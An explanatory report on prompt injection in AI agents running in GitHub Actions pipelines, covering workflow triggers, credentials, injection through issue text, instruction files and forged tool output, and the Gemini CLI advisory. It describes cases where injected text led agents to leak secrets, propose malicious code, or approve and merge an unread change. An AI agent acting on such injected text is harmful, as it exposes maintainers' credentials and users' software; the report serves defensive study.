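# Prompt injection and privilege abuse in AI agents that run in CI pipelines

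## What changes when an AI agent runs inside a CI pipeline?

Continuous integration (CI) means building and testing a software project automatically whenever somebody proposes or makes a change to it. The jobs that do this form the project's CI pipeline. Projects also use the pipeline for other tasks, such as labelling bug reports and publishing releases. Traditionally, these jobs ran fixed commands that a maintainer had written. Many projects now also run an AI agent in the pipeline, which is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools such as a command shell or the GitHub interface.

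An AI agent in a CI pipeline might sort bug reports, review proposed code or write a fix. To do this, it has to read what people send to the project, and anyone can send something to a public project. The agent also works with the project's credentials. Prompt injection means placing text in the material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Researchers have studied this problem in pipelines mostly on GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, so this section introduces GitHub's terms first.

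### One pull request through an ordinary pipeline

The maintainers of an imaginary open-source library for reading dates keep it in a public repository, which contains the project's files and the full history of changes to them. The repository's default branch holds the current official version, and only the maintainers have write access to it.

Ana, who has never dealt with the project, notices that the library mishandles leap years. She could open an issue, a public post with a title and a body in the project's tracker, and let someone else fix the bug. Instead, she makes a fork, her own copy of the repository that she can change freely, and fixes the bug there. Then she opens a pull request, which asks the maintainers to merge her change into the original, or "base", repository.

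Events such as opening a pull request start workflows. A workflow is a file in the repository that specifies which events, called triggers, start which jobs and with what permissions. GitHub defines a job as a set of steps that run in order on one runner, the machine that executes them. Each step either runs a script or calls an "action", a reusable component that someone else may have written. GitHub supplies a fresh virtual machine for each run, but a project can also host its own runners.

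The date library has a test workflow with the trigger `pull_request`. Because Ana is a first-time contributor, a maintainer may have to approve the run before it starts. The first step copies the code onto the runner. With this trigger, the copy is a trial merge of Ana's change into the default branch, so the tests run on the project as it would be after a real merge. Later steps install the library's dependencies and run the tests. The tests pass, and a maintainer reads the change and merges it. The merge creates a push event on the default branch, which triggers a second workflow that builds the package and publishes it to the registry from which users install it.

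The test run executed code that a stranger wrote. Ana could have put anything into the tests or the build script. She could even have rewritten the workflow, since for `pull_request` GitHub also takes the workflow file from the trial merge. This is tolerable because GitHub gives the job very little to steal or misuse.

### The credentials a job can hold

GitHub creates a new job token, named `GITHUB_TOKEN`, for each job and confines it to the repository that contains the workflow. The job can use the token for actions such as reading files, adding a label or pushing a commit, as far as the workflow's permission settings allow. The token expires when the job ends or when it reaches a maximum age. On GitHub's own runners the maximum age is six hours, which is also the longest a job can run. On a self-hosted runner a job can last five days, but GitHub will refresh the token for no more than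 24 hours.

Secrets last longer. A secret is a stored credential that a workflow can be given, such as a model provider's key or the token that publishes the date library to its registry. Maintainers save it in the repository or organisation settings, and the workflow passes it to whichever step needs it. It isn't revoked when the job ends. *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, Anthropic's manual for running its coding agent in workflows, reminds people who uninstall the agent that even deleting a secret from GitHub leaves the underlying credential valid. To retire the key, they also have to delete it at Anthropic.

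An OIDC token, named after the OpenID Connect standard, can replace some stored secrets. It is a short-lived signed statement of a job's identity that the job can exchange for access to another service. GitHub's *OpenID Connect* sets out the exchange:

1. The maintainers tell a cloud provider which workflows it should trust, and for which role.
2. When the job runs, one of its steps asks GitHub for a token. GitHub signs a statement, unique to that job, which includes the repository, the branch, the workflow and the event that started it.
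3. The step presents the statement to the cloud provider, which compares these details with the conditions the maintainers set.
4. If they match, the provider issues an access token that works only for the duration of the job.

The repository's settings contain no password to steal, but the job still has access while it runs. The signed statement identifies the job, regardless of whose text is influencing what the job does.

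### Two triggers for the same pull request

GitHub's `pull_request` and `pull_request_target` triggers respond to the same pull request activity but give jobs very different credentials. When a pull request comes from a fork, `pull_request` gives the job a read-only token and no other secrets. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that this restriction exists because the workflow file comes from a commit controlled by someone without write access.

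With `pull_request_target`, GitHub takes the workflow file from the base repository's default branch. The standard checkout step also copies that branch unless the workflow's author configures it otherwise. By default, only code that the maintainers have already accepted will run, so GitHub considers it safe to supply secrets and a write token. The trigger exists for tasks that a read-only token could not do, such as labelling or commenting on a pull request from a fork.

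| For a pull request from a fork to a public repository | `pull_request` | `pull_request_target` |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the workflow file | Trial merge of the proposed change | Default branch |
| Code that the checkout step copies by default | Trial merge of the proposed change | Default branch |
| Job token | Read-only | Can read and write |
| Other secrets | None | Repository and organisation secrets |
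| Runs if the change conflicts with the default branch | No | Yes |

GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* confirms the table's main contrast, stating that a `pull_request` run from a fork receives only one credential, a read-only job token. The table has two exceptions. A pull request from a branch inside the same repository normally gets secrets under either trigger, because its author already has write access. In a private repository, an administrator can also choose to send secrets and write tokens to workflows from forks, according to RunsOn, a vendor of CI runners.

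`pull_request_target` becomes dangerous when a workflow's author overrides the default and runs the fork's code, often because the tests need a secret. Ana's build script would then run with access to the project's credentials. Security people call this a "pwn request", and GitHub blames the pattern for multiple supply-chain compromises, or attacks that reach a program's users through the process that builds and ships it. Slashdot's *Python Devs Document 'De-fanging Dangerous Triggers In GitHub Actions'* (2026) reported a similar warning from two security developers at the Python Software Foundation, who said in November 2026 that a handful of triggers let strangers start workflows that may have access to secrets.

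GitHub has since changed the default. Under the schedule in GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026), Actions blocks the trigger in every public repository from December 2, 2026, unless a policy explicitly allows it. Private and internal repositories keep the old behaviour. The block doesn't cover other triggers, so a workflow that starts when somebody comments on an issue can still run with secrets.

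### An agent in place of a script

Suppose the date library also has a workflow that labels new issues. In its old form, a script adds the label "bug" if the title contains the word "crash". Anyone can open an issue, so the script reads text written by strangers. As long as it handles the title purely as data, a stranger who crafts a title to manipulate it can only get the wrong label.

Now the maintainers replace the script with an agent. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a simplified version of such a workflow from OpenAI's repository for Codex, its coding agent. When somebody opens an issue, the first job gives Codex a prompt containing the issue's title and body and the maintainers' request to choose suitable labels. A second job takes the agent's answer and applies the labels with an ordinary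 command. A setting lets any GitHub user trigger the workflow, which makes sense for a tool that sorts the public's issues.

The software around an agent's model is called the harness. In Claude Code Action, Anthropic's agent for GitHub workflows, the harness parses the event, fetches the text of the issue or pull request, builds the prompt and connects the tools before it calls the model, according to Microsoft's account. The model therefore receives the maintainers' instructions together with text that a stranger may have written. Depending on the task, an agent may also read repository files, comments, logs and the results of earlier steps. Most projects that use Claude's agent seriously will also want an instruction file in the repository, which the agent loads as guidance from the project.

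Agents in CI pipelines vary widely in how they can act on what they read. Wang and colleagues classified 1,033 GitHub actions that their search had flagged as possibly AI-assisted. They counted 160 as agentic, meaning they could take actions such as editing files, running shell commands or posting comments. Another 572 used a language model without such abilities, typically to return text, and the remaining 301 used no language model. The range is also wide within a single product. Anthropic's agent, when run automatically with a plain written prompt, has no shell and no access to GitHub's interface until the maintainers grant those tools.

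By default, Anthropic's action identifies itself to GitHub as the Claude GitHub App and uses that app's permission to read and write the repository's files, issues and pull requests. A workflow can pass the action the job token instead. Either way, the agent does not act with the permissions of the person whose text it is reading, so a job that reads Ana's issue may be able to push a commit to the date library even though Ana cannot.

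Anthropic's action checks who started the run. On issue and pull request events, that person must have write access, and bots need explicit permission. This is inconvenient for the date library, because most people who report bugs lack write access and the maintainers would have to make an exception for them. The check also covers only the person who starts the run, so a maintainer with write access may still run the agent on a discussion that strangers wrote.

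Code review is also harder to automate for pull requests from forks. An agent usually needs a provider's key to reach its model, and the project stores that key as a secret, but a `pull_request` run from a fork receives no secrets. According to Anthropic's manual, its example review workflow therefore reviews only pull requests from branches in the same repository when that repository is public. Ana's pull request gets no review, though it is arguably the one on which the maintainers would most like a second opinion. A project that wants automatic reviews of outsiders' work needs a trigger that supplies the key. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) had the same problem with Google's Gemini in *GitInject*, a test framework that runs attacks against real workflows in throwaway repositories. They changed Gemini's workflow from `pull_request` to `pull_request_target` to make the secrets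 available.

GitHub's safety argument for `pull_request_target` is weaker when the workflow runs an AI agent. GitHub tells maintainers to make sure that a fork's code is "only ever inspected as data and never executed". This works for a conventional tool such as a line counter, because the meaning of the text doesn't affect what the program does. A reviewing agent also only inspects the files, but it interprets the text, so a sentence in a code comment can change what it does next. A workflow can therefore follow GitHub's rule against executing the fork's code and still let an outsider steer a job that holds secrets.

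### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

The software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form ends up as part of a database command. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) attributes both attacks to mixing trusted and untrusted content. He distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which someone directly tricks a model into producing embarrassing or forbidden output. Maintainers who mistake prompt injection for a kind of jailbreaking may conclude that it is the model vendor's problem, even though the project's own credentials are at risk.

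Models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they receive the operator's instructions and outside material as a single sequence of tokens, the small units of text they process, and cannot reliably judge an instruction by its origin. Telling the agent in its prompt to ignore instructions inside an issue lowers the risk, but the same model can respond differently to the same text on different occasions, and an attacker can keep rephrasing a request. About a year after Willison wrote in June 2025, Isbarov and colleagues described the leading models as increasingly resistant to instructions in the body of a pull request or issue, though they still got at least one serious attack to work against every provider they tested.

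Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a test for when prompt injection can lead to data theft. An agent is at risk if it has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can send that data outside. Isbarov and colleagues apply this test to CI agents, and it works well on the date library.

An agent that triages issues on a public repository reads untrusted content from the start, in the title and body of every issue. Although the code is public, the job also has private credentials, including the provider's key, the job token, and any other secrets the maintainers have passed to it. Whether the agent can leak them depends on its tools. If it can only return labels for a second job to apply, and has no shell or web access, it has little room to send data out. The maintainers might then make a change that looks harmless, such as letting the agent answer each reporter with a friendly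 comment. Comments on a public repository are visible to everyone, so if the agent can also reach the job's credentials, it now has untrusted input, private data, and a way to send that data out.

The reviewing agent's exposure also depends on the trigger. Under `pull_request`, Ana's text would reach a job with a read-only token and no secrets, so there would be almost nothing to steal, but the agent would also lack the key it needs to run. Under `pull_request_target`, the job has that key and any other secret the workflow uses, and the agent could leak them in its public review comment. Attackers have already exploited a similar setup. The Hacker News (2026) reported that in February 2026 an instruction in an issue title let attackers steal a publishing token from Cline, a coding-agent project.

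The trifecta is a little too narrow as a test for CI because it was designed for data theft. An agent with write access can do harm without sending anything out, for example by committing a bad change. So can a reviewing agent that is persuaded to approve one, which is called judgement manipulation. Microsoft's guidance for workflows uses a broader third condition, which covers any ability to change state as well as to communicate externally. That wording suits pipelines better because their purpose is to change things.

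### How many workflows name an agent

Isbarov and colleagues ran searches of the code on GitHub in September 2026 and got these approximate counts of workflow files:

| Action named in the file | Workflow files |
|---|---|
| Claude Code Action (Anthropic) | 30,300 |
| Codex Action (OpenAI) | 2,200 |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | 1,600 |

These figures count workflow files rather than active projects. A file can remain for years in a repository that nobody maintains, and one project can have several files. Anthropic's installer offers two, one to answer mentions of the agent and one to review pull requests, so a project that accepts both adds two to the Claude figure. In a collection of workflows that use AI-assisted actions from many suppliers, Wang and colleagues found 13,392 files in 10,792 repositories, or about five files for every four repositories.

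The searches will also have missed some agents, because a workflow can start one from the command line without naming any of the three actions, and a public code search does not cover other people's private repositories. The figures therefore support little more exact than "thousands of public repositories have set up an agent in CI". They don't measure how many of those agents a stranger can reach, which depends on the trigger, the access check and the tools in each workflow file.

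## How does a stranger's issue or pull request become an instruction?

When Ana opens an issue on the date library, GitHub gives the workflow a record of the event. GitHub fills in some fields, such as the issue's number and Ana's username, and Ana writes the title and body. A workflow file can refer to any of these fields with a placeholder such as `${{ github.event.issue.title }}`, which GitHub replaces with the field's text before the step runs.

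A maintainer who wants an agent to sort issues can therefore write the prompt as a template, with a request to choose suitable labels followed by placeholders for the issue's title and body. The model receives the filled-in template as one continuous text, with the maintainer's words first and Ana's after them. If Ana's part contains a sentence that reads like a request from the maintainer, the model may act on it.

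Pull requests and comments can reach a prompt in the same way. GitHub's *Script injections* tells maintainers to distrust event fields whose names end in words such as `title`, `body`, `message` or `head_ref` (the name of a pull request's branch). That warning is about script injection, in which an outsider's text becomes part of a shell command. Maintainers can prevent this by passing the text to the command purely as data. Script injection also requires the text to be valid code, whereas a prompt injection can be an ordinary English sentence.

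The maintainers may never see that sentence. Microsoft (2026) found an issue with instructions inside an HTML comment. GitHub hides such comments on the displayed page, but the model reads the raw text. Anyone investigating an agent's odd behavior should therefore check the issue's source as well as the displayed page.

### Why the model can't tell whose words are whose

SQL injection, the attack prompt injection is named after, has a dependable fix. A programmer sends the database a query with a placeholder and supplies the user's text separately, so the database never interprets that text as a command. In the December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent fix because they process commands and data as the same stream of tokens.

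Developers can still put the issue between tags, tell the model that everything inside is data, or use a model trained to give instructions priority. David C accepts that such measures make an attack harder, but they all add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't enforce. Blocking suspicious phrases is even weaker, because an attacker can rephrase them.

David C prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", a program with privileges that someone without them can exploit to act on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit what a confused model could do. The article also includes a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's.

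The rule makes labeling awkward for the date library. Ana can open an issue but can't label it, so an agent that reads her issue shouldn't be able to label it either. Something else has to apply the labels, using the agent's answer. This design is sensible, but it gives Ana's text a second way to cause harm, through that answer.

### Agentic workflow injection and its two patterns

Wang and colleagues call the general fault agentic workflow injection. It occurs when text that an outsider controls enters an agent's prompt or other input and influences the agent or later steps under the workflow's authority. The outsider in their definition has no special access and can't edit workflow files, settings or secrets. They can only do what GitHub allows the public to do, such as open issues, comment and submit pull requests.

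In the prompt-to-agent pattern, text in an issue or pull request directs how the agent uses its own tools. Microsoft describes a case on a fork of a large open-source documentation project, where an agent could search the repository, read its files and open pull requests. Somebody submitted an issue worded as a feature request, and the agent responded by proposing a change that added hidden malicious code to a documentation page. The person didn't need write access because the agent had the tools to propose the change. Microsoft believes the person was using the fork to test what worked. The code would have reached the site's visitors only if a maintainer or an automated job had merged it.

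In the prompt-to-script pattern, the stranger's text shapes the model's answer, and an ordinary step then acts on that answer without checking it properly. This can happen even if the model has no tools. For example, one of GitHub's own starter workflows asked a model to summarise each new issue and posted the summary as a comment. The workflow pasted the summary directly into a shell command, so a stranger who influenced the wording could potentially get the runner to execute part of it as code. GitHub changed the template in late February 2026 to pass the summary as data. Wang and colleagues still found 93 workflows in other repositories that had copied the older version.

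| | Prompt-to-agent | Prompt-to-script |
|---|---|---|
| What the stranger's text influences | The agent's tool calls | An answer that a later step uses |
| Does the model need tools? | Yes | No |
| Where the damage happens | In the agent's step | In the later step |
| What limits the damage | Fewer tools and credentials for the agent | Checks on the answer before any step uses it |

One workflow can contain both patterns. Wang and colleagues surveyed 13,392 workflows and found that prompt-to-script was much more common than the other pattern. It is easy to overlook because the step that does the damage may contain no AI. Their scanner therefore assumes that once a model has read a stranger's text, the stranger may have influenced everything it returns. This assumption exaggerates the danger in some cases, but it is also a good one to make when reviewing a workflow by hand.

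The scanner reports a workflow even if its prompt tells the agent to ignore injection attempts. It counts controls outside the model as safeguards, such as a check on who may start the run or a maintainer's approval.

### The issue labeller in OpenAI's Codex repository

Wang and colleagues show both patterns in one file, a simplified version of OpenAI's *Issue Labeler*. An April 2026 copy of OpenAI's own file has more safeguards, which makes it a better test of what is still missing.

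As in the simplified version, one job chooses labels for a new issue and another applies them. Somebody can also request a new attempt by adding a particular label. The full file shows what each job can do:

1. The first job has a provider key and permission to read the repository's files. Its prompt lists 24 permitted labels with a short explanation of each. Codex must return a list of labels in a fixed format.
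2. The second job has permission to change issues. It checks that the answer contains a list, and then asks GitHub to add every label on it to the issue.

Prompt-to-agent injection arises in the first job, where the stranger's title and body come after OpenAI's instructions in the same prompt. Any GitHub user can start the run, so the stranger can reach the agent without anyone's help. A successful injection could make Codex use its tools for something other than choosing labels, but it couldn't use the job token to change the repository, because the job's permissions are read-only. The provider's key is a more valuable target than the token. According to the action's manual, OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action*, the action by default removes administrator rights on the runner before starting Codex, to protect secrets in memory. The labeller doesn't override that default.

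Prompt-to-script injection arises between the jobs. The list of 24 labels appears only in the prompt, and the model may not follow it. The format check confirms that the answer is a list of text strings but doesn't check their content. If the text of an issue leads Codex to return another label that exists in the repository, the second job will try to apply it. The effect depends on what the project uses its labels for.

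The second job could close most of this gap by checking each returned label against a fixed list of the 24 permitted ones and discarding any others. It could also enforce the rule, now only in the prompt, that every issue gets exactly one of "bug", "enhancement" and "documentation". A stranger could still get a feature request labelled as a bug, but the second job could then do little worse than that. The check works however persuasive the issue is, because the second job never interprets the issue's text.

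The list has to cover everything the later step uses. Google published an example workflow for Gemini in which the model returned both the labels and the number of the issue to label. Wang and colleagues found that the workflow checked the labels but not the number, so one malicious issue could change the labels on a different issue or pull request. More than 100 other workflows had adopted the example or a close variant. Google corrected the example after the researchers reported the flaw. OpenAI's labeller avoids this mistake because its second job takes the issue number from GitHub's event record, not from the model's output.

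Wang and colleagues list OpenAI's response to their report as "acknowledged", while most other maintainers who replied had fixed or accepted the fault. OpenAI's position seems defensible. The labeller meets the definition of agentic workflow injection, but its two-job design already denies the agent permission to change issues, and the published example doesn't show a key being stolen.

### The PromptPwnd disclosure

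Aikido Security, which sells code-scanning tools, had reported the same kind of fault in December 2025. Its disclosure, Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, described GitHub and GitLab workflows that put strangers' text into prompts and gave the model privileged tools. It named Gemini CLI, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and GitHub AI Inference.

The best-supported example is Google's repository for Gemini CLI, its command-line coding agent. A workflow there used Gemini to sort new issues. The job held a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a job token that could change issues and pull requests, and the agent could run a few commands for reading, editing and commenting on issues. Aikido copied the repository to a private fork, substituted test credentials and submitted an issue with instructions hidden in its text. The agent followed them and wrote the credentials into the body of the issue, which anyone could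 have read if the repository had been public. Google fixed its repository within four days of Aikido's report.

Google's workflow took the usual precaution against script injection by passing the title and body through environment variables, so the shell would not run them as code. The model received the same words anyway. A maintainer who has followed the advice on script injection may therefore still be vulnerable to prompt injection.

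Daelman says the other tools' exposure depends more on how they are configured. The Codex and Claude actions normally check for write access, and a workflow becomes exposed when its author turns that check off. For Codex, Daelman says the author must also weaken the setting that removes administrator rights. By that standard, OpenAI's labeller is not vulnerable. Wang and colleagues include it among their cases because they also count a stranger's influence over labels, while Daelman is mostly concerned with stolen credentials and commands run on the runner.

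Aikido also claimed that the fault affected at least five Fortune 500 companies and was probably present in many others. It didn't name the companies or explain how it counted them, and "affected" doesn't necessarily mean that anyone attacked them. Daelman wrote that only some workflows had confirmed exploit paths at the time, and that some of those required a collaborator's permissions. The Decoder repeated the company count but attributed it to Aikido, so it isn't a second source. The demonstration on the Gemini fork is good evidence that the attack worked against a real workflow design. The company count is an estimate from a vendor whose product detects the fault, and outsiders can't check it.

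Later disclosures make it seem less likely that the demonstrated problem is peculiar to Google's workflow. In April 2026, SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reported that the security engineer Aonan Guan had confirmed an attack against one tool each from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a study of hidden text aimed at AI agents on GitHub, summarises disclosures in which researchers used pull request titles and issue comments to steal credentials from these three companies' agents. In *GitLost*, Levi described how an issue in a public repository got an agent to reveal data from the same organisation's private repositories.

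These attacks don't always work. Isbarov and colleagues tried five that relied on the text of an issue or pull request and confirmed that three worked. An issue containing a direct request for a credential failed against the Claude and Gemini workflows they tried it on.

### When the agent mistakes a stranger's data for a trusted record

An outsider can also mislead an agent without giving it any instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) describes attacks in which the agent still does what its operator asked but relies on false information.

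Tools return structured data. When an agent fetches a discussion from GitHub, each comment arrives with its author's name and role, which GitHub supplies, and its text, which the author wrote. A conventional program parses this structure strictly and can't confuse the two. A model infers the structure from the text, so it can mistake part of a comment that imitates the format, even inexactly, for an additional comment from somebody else.

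Choi and colleagues express the difference from ordinary prompt injection in two lines. *I* stands for the operator's instructions, *T* for trusted data, *U* for untrusted data and *A* for what the attacker adds:

- Instruction injection: LLM(*I*, (*T*, *U* + *A*)) ≈ LLM(*I* + *A*, (*T*, *U*))
- Data injection: LLM(*I*, (*T*, *U* + *A*)) ≈ LLM(*I*, (*T* + *A*, *U*))

In both lines, the attacker's text starts among the untrusted data. Instruction injection makes the model behave almost as if the operator had written that text, while data injection makes it behave almost as if a trusted tool had supplied it.

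Researchers demonstrated two versions of the attack on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In the first, a developer asked the agent to apply a fix that a maintainer had recommended in an issue, and the agent mistook a stranger's comment for the maintainer's. In the second, the agent was supposed to review a pull request and merge it if the code was sound. The pull request's description included text that looked like the output of a tool that had fetched the code. The agent reviewed the harmless change shown in that fake output, approved it, and merged the real change without reading it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the reports.

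A developer had started these agents, which asked for approval before running a command. The approval request was little help, because the agent's explanation was based on the same mistake. An automatic pipeline may not ask for approval at all, and its agents can fetch issues with the same GitHub tools that Choi and colleagues used. The attack should therefore also work in CI, though their experiments don't measure how often.

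Separate tests gave six models structured data such as emails, calendar entries and GitHub comments. When the data was in JSON, a common format for tool results, the models accepted the planted information in 31% to 43% of attempts. Choi and colleagues also ran an agent based on GPT-5.2 through simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Ordinary instruction injection succeeded 0.2% of the time, while data injection succeeded 49.1% of the time. All these models date from the second half of 2025, so the exact rates may be out of date. The contrast is still worrying because it suggests that training a model to ignore instructions in its data does little to stop it from accepting false data.

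A filter designed to spot injected instructions caught none of the 108 data attacks. The only tested defence that stopped them all tracked the origin of every piece of data and restricted its use, but with it the agent completed only 36.5% of its legitimate tasks, down from 86.5%.

Prompts often tell an agent to follow only what maintainers say, but an agent that obeys can still be wrong about who the maintainers are. It is safer for ordinary code to check each author against GitHub's records and remove text from anyone who isn't a maintainer before the model sees it. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, describes a system that does this. But the group also points out that agents that sort and label issues need to read what the community writes, so the date library can't hide Ana's bug report from its labeling agent.

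### Does it help to pass only the issue number?

Wang and colleagues suggest a compromise for sorting public issues. The workflow puts only the issue's number in the prompt, and the agent fetches the title and body itself with a restricted command. GitHub assigns the number, so an outsider can't hide instructions in it.

The maintainer's prompt now contains only the maintainer's words, and Ana's text arrives separately as the result of a tool call. AI companies train models to give tool results less authority than prompts. This may partly explain why ordinary instruction injection did so badly against GPT-5.2 in the tests by Choi and colleagues, where the attacks also arrived through tool results. They didn't try the same attacks with the text inserted into the prompt, so it is unknown how much separating the two helps.

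But the agent still reads the stranger's words. Daelman reports that when a workflow let anyone start Claude's action, Aikido could almost always get it to leak a privileged job token, even if Claude had fetched the text with its own tools. This contradicts the idea that fetching makes the text safe, though "almost always" is hard to interpret because the disclosure doesn't give the number of attempts. Data injection is no easier to rule out, since it imitates the format of tool results.

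Passing only the number could also make a workflow look safer than it is. The scanner that Wang and colleagues built traces event fields, such as the title and body, into the prompt. It would probably stop reporting a workflow without such a path, even though a malicious issue would still reach the model when its text was fetched. The prompt-to-script risk also remains, because the fetched text can influence the answer just as the inserted text did. Wang and colleagues also recommend strict checks on the answer, access controls and minimal permissions.

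Having a simple labeller fetch the issue also means giving it abilities it doesn't otherwise need. A model that receives the issue in its prompt can choose labels without any tools, but one that fetches the issue needs a command it can run and usually a token to run it with. For the date library, a model with no tools, followed by a job that accepts only labels from a fixed list, seems the better choice. Passing only the issue number makes more sense for an agent that already needs to read the repository and its discussions to do its work.

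## How can an unmerged pull request change what the pipeline obeys?

Unlike an issue, which contains only text, a pull request also brings files. When a workflow copies a pull request onto the runner, the outsider's versions of those files replace the project's own. Some of these files control what the pipeline does next, so an outsider can sometimes change its behavior before any maintainer has accepted the pull request. Security researchers had named this problem before AI agents were common in pipelines.

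### Poisoned pipeline execution

Poisoned pipeline execution is an attack that makes a CI system run an outsider's content by changing files or inputs that the pipeline uses. OWASP, a software security non-profit, included it as CICD-SEC-4 in its 2022 list of ten CI/CD security risks. ("CD" is continuous delivery, the automatic release of finished software.) Two employees of Cider Security founded the list, and one of them, Omer Gil, also wrote about the attack on Cider's blog. Cider's account is now available as Palo Alto Networks' *Poisoned Pipeline Execution (PPE)* (2023).

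The attacker in that account has no access to the CI system. For the attack to work, they must change something in the repository that the pipeline reads, and the pipeline must run on the change before anyone reviews it. The job must also be able to reach something private, such as a secret or another machine on the network.

The outsider can attack directly by changing the file that defines the pipeline, which on GitHub is the workflow file. The outsider can also attack indirectly by leaving that file alone and changing something it runs, such as a build script, a test or the configuration of a code checker. Ana's leap-year fix could have included either change.

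Cider's public form is the direct or indirect form carried out by an anonymous stranger. To change a company's private repository, an attacker would normally have to take over an employee's account. But a public project accepts pull requests from anyone, so a stranger can attack it if its pipeline runs them without review.

Cider recommends keeping the pipeline's definition in a protected branch. GitHub's `pull_request_target` trigger, which ignores the fork's workflow file, has a similar effect. These measures stop the direct form of the attack but not the indirect one, since the trusted workflow may still run the fork's tests. Cider points out that protecting every file a workflow runs is difficult because each may load others.

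Travis Biehn, a security consultant at Synopsys, called the attack "an unlikely choice for an attacker" in PortSwigger's *Attack vector abuses permissions to force CI pipelines to execute arbitrary commands*. This is a reasonable view of private repositories, where someone who has already stolen a developer's account has other options. It now looks less reasonable for public ones, given the supply-chain compromises that GitHub blames on workflows that run a fork's code with access to secrets.

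### Files written for an agent

Using an agent increases the number of files through which an outsider can influence the pipeline. Maintainers write an instruction file, such as `CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.md` or `GEMINI.md`, to tell an agent how to build the project and which conventions to follow. The harness loads this file from the agent's working folder and gives its contents to the model as project guidance. If that folder contains a copy of a pull request, the harness may load the outsider's version of the file.

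Isbarov and colleagues call this config-file injection and confirmed that it works in live workflows. They explain that the model receives the file as an instruction from the operator before it starts reviewing the change, which gives the file more authority than a pull request's description. The file also avoids much of the resistance leading models now show to injected text, because the model is supposed to follow project guidance.

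| What the pull request changes | What acts on the change | What the outsider has to write |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow file | CI system | Pipeline commands |
| Test or build script | Test or build tool | Code |
| Agent's settings file | Harness | Settings |
| Agent's instruction file | Model | Ordinary sentences |

Whether the outsider's file reaches the agent depends partly on the trigger. The standard checkout includes the file under `pull_request` but not under `pull_request_target`. A maintainer who wants a thorough review has good reason to override the `pull_request_target` default, because the agent can then explore the proposed code instead of seeing only the changed lines. GitHub's rule against executing a fork's code doesn't protect against this, because the harness only has to read the instruction file, not execute it.

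Researchers had already attacked instruction files on developers' own computers. Isbarov and colleagues cite the Rules File Backdoor, which put instructions in the rule files of two coding assistants and hid them from human reviewers. They also cite AIShellJack, a set of 314 attacks that got assistants to run malicious commands up to 84% of the time. A developer was present in those attacks, and the project had already adopted the file from a template or a public collection. In CI, nobody may be watching, and the file can come from a pull request that no maintainer has read.

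An instruction file can also lead an agent to trigger ordinary code. The Hacker News (2026) reported a flaw in the coding tool Cursor, before version 2.5, that let a downloaded project's `AGENTS.md` direct the agent to perform a routine Git operation, which ran a program hidden in the project. Assaf Levkovich, the researcher who described the flaw, attributed it to an interaction between Git features that becomes exploitable when an agent runs Git commands by itself. The reported case took place on a developer's machine, but CI agents also run Git commands in folders that strangers have influenced.

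### The Gemini CLI advisory

On April 24, 2026, Google published an advisory about two faults in Gemini CLI and in `run-gemini-cli`, the action that runs it in GitHub workflows. OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists the advisory as *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), with a severity score of 10.0, the maximum.

One fault was that earlier versions of Gemini CLI automatically trusted the folder they ran in when no developer was present. Gemini CLI can ask a developer to approve a folder before it loads any settings from it, but in a CI pipeline it runs unattended, or in "headless mode". In this mode, the earlier versions loaded whatever Gemini settings and environment variables (named values that programs read to configure themselves) they found in the folder. If the folder held a stranger's pull request, the stranger had written those settings and could use them to run commands on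 the runner.

The other fault concerned tool restrictions. A maintainer could give Gemini CLI an allowlist of the few commands it could run. In auto-approve mode, which Google named "yolo", the harness ignored the details of that list. In the advisory's example, permission to run one command that prints text became permission to run any command. Google had recommended a strict allowlist for workflows that sort public issues, so maintainers who followed that advice and used auto-approve had much less protection than they thought.

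| | Automatic folder trust | Unenforced allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| What the outsider supplies | Settings in a pull request | Text that the agent reads, such as an issue |
| Must the model follow an injected instruction? | No | Yes |
| What the harness did wrong | Loaded a stranger's settings as the project's | Ran commands that the maintainer had not permitted |
| Who reported it | Elad Meged, Novee Security | Dan Lisichkin, Pillar Security |
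| After the repair | A workflow must declare that it trusts the folder | The allowlist also applies in auto-approve mode |

Google fixed both flaws in Gemini CLI 0.39.1 and in the preview release 0.40.0-preview.3. Versions of the action before 0.1.22 are affected. The action downloads the latest Gemini CLI by default, but a workflow that pins a specific version keeps using it until someone edits the workflow file. Google warned that some workflows might fail silently after the update because they had relied on commands that weren't in their allowlists.

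The advisory had no CVE number, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability, when The Hacker News reported on it in April. Google published one, CVE-2026-12537, on June 24. MITRE's official record, *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), links to Google's advisory and confirms the 0.39.1 and 0.1.22 version limits and the score of 10.0. It credits Meged and Devansh Batham but not Pillar. It describes only the folder-trust fault, so a maintainer who looks up the CVE number alone could miss the allowlist fault.

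The severity score varies by source and scoring version. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists 10.0 under version 4 of the scoring system but 7.8 under version 3, while OSV lists 10.0 for the whole advisory under version 3.1. The faults were serious and easy to reach, but these records contain no evidence that criminals used them, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation on the day Google published the CVE record.

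### A failure of the harness or of the model?

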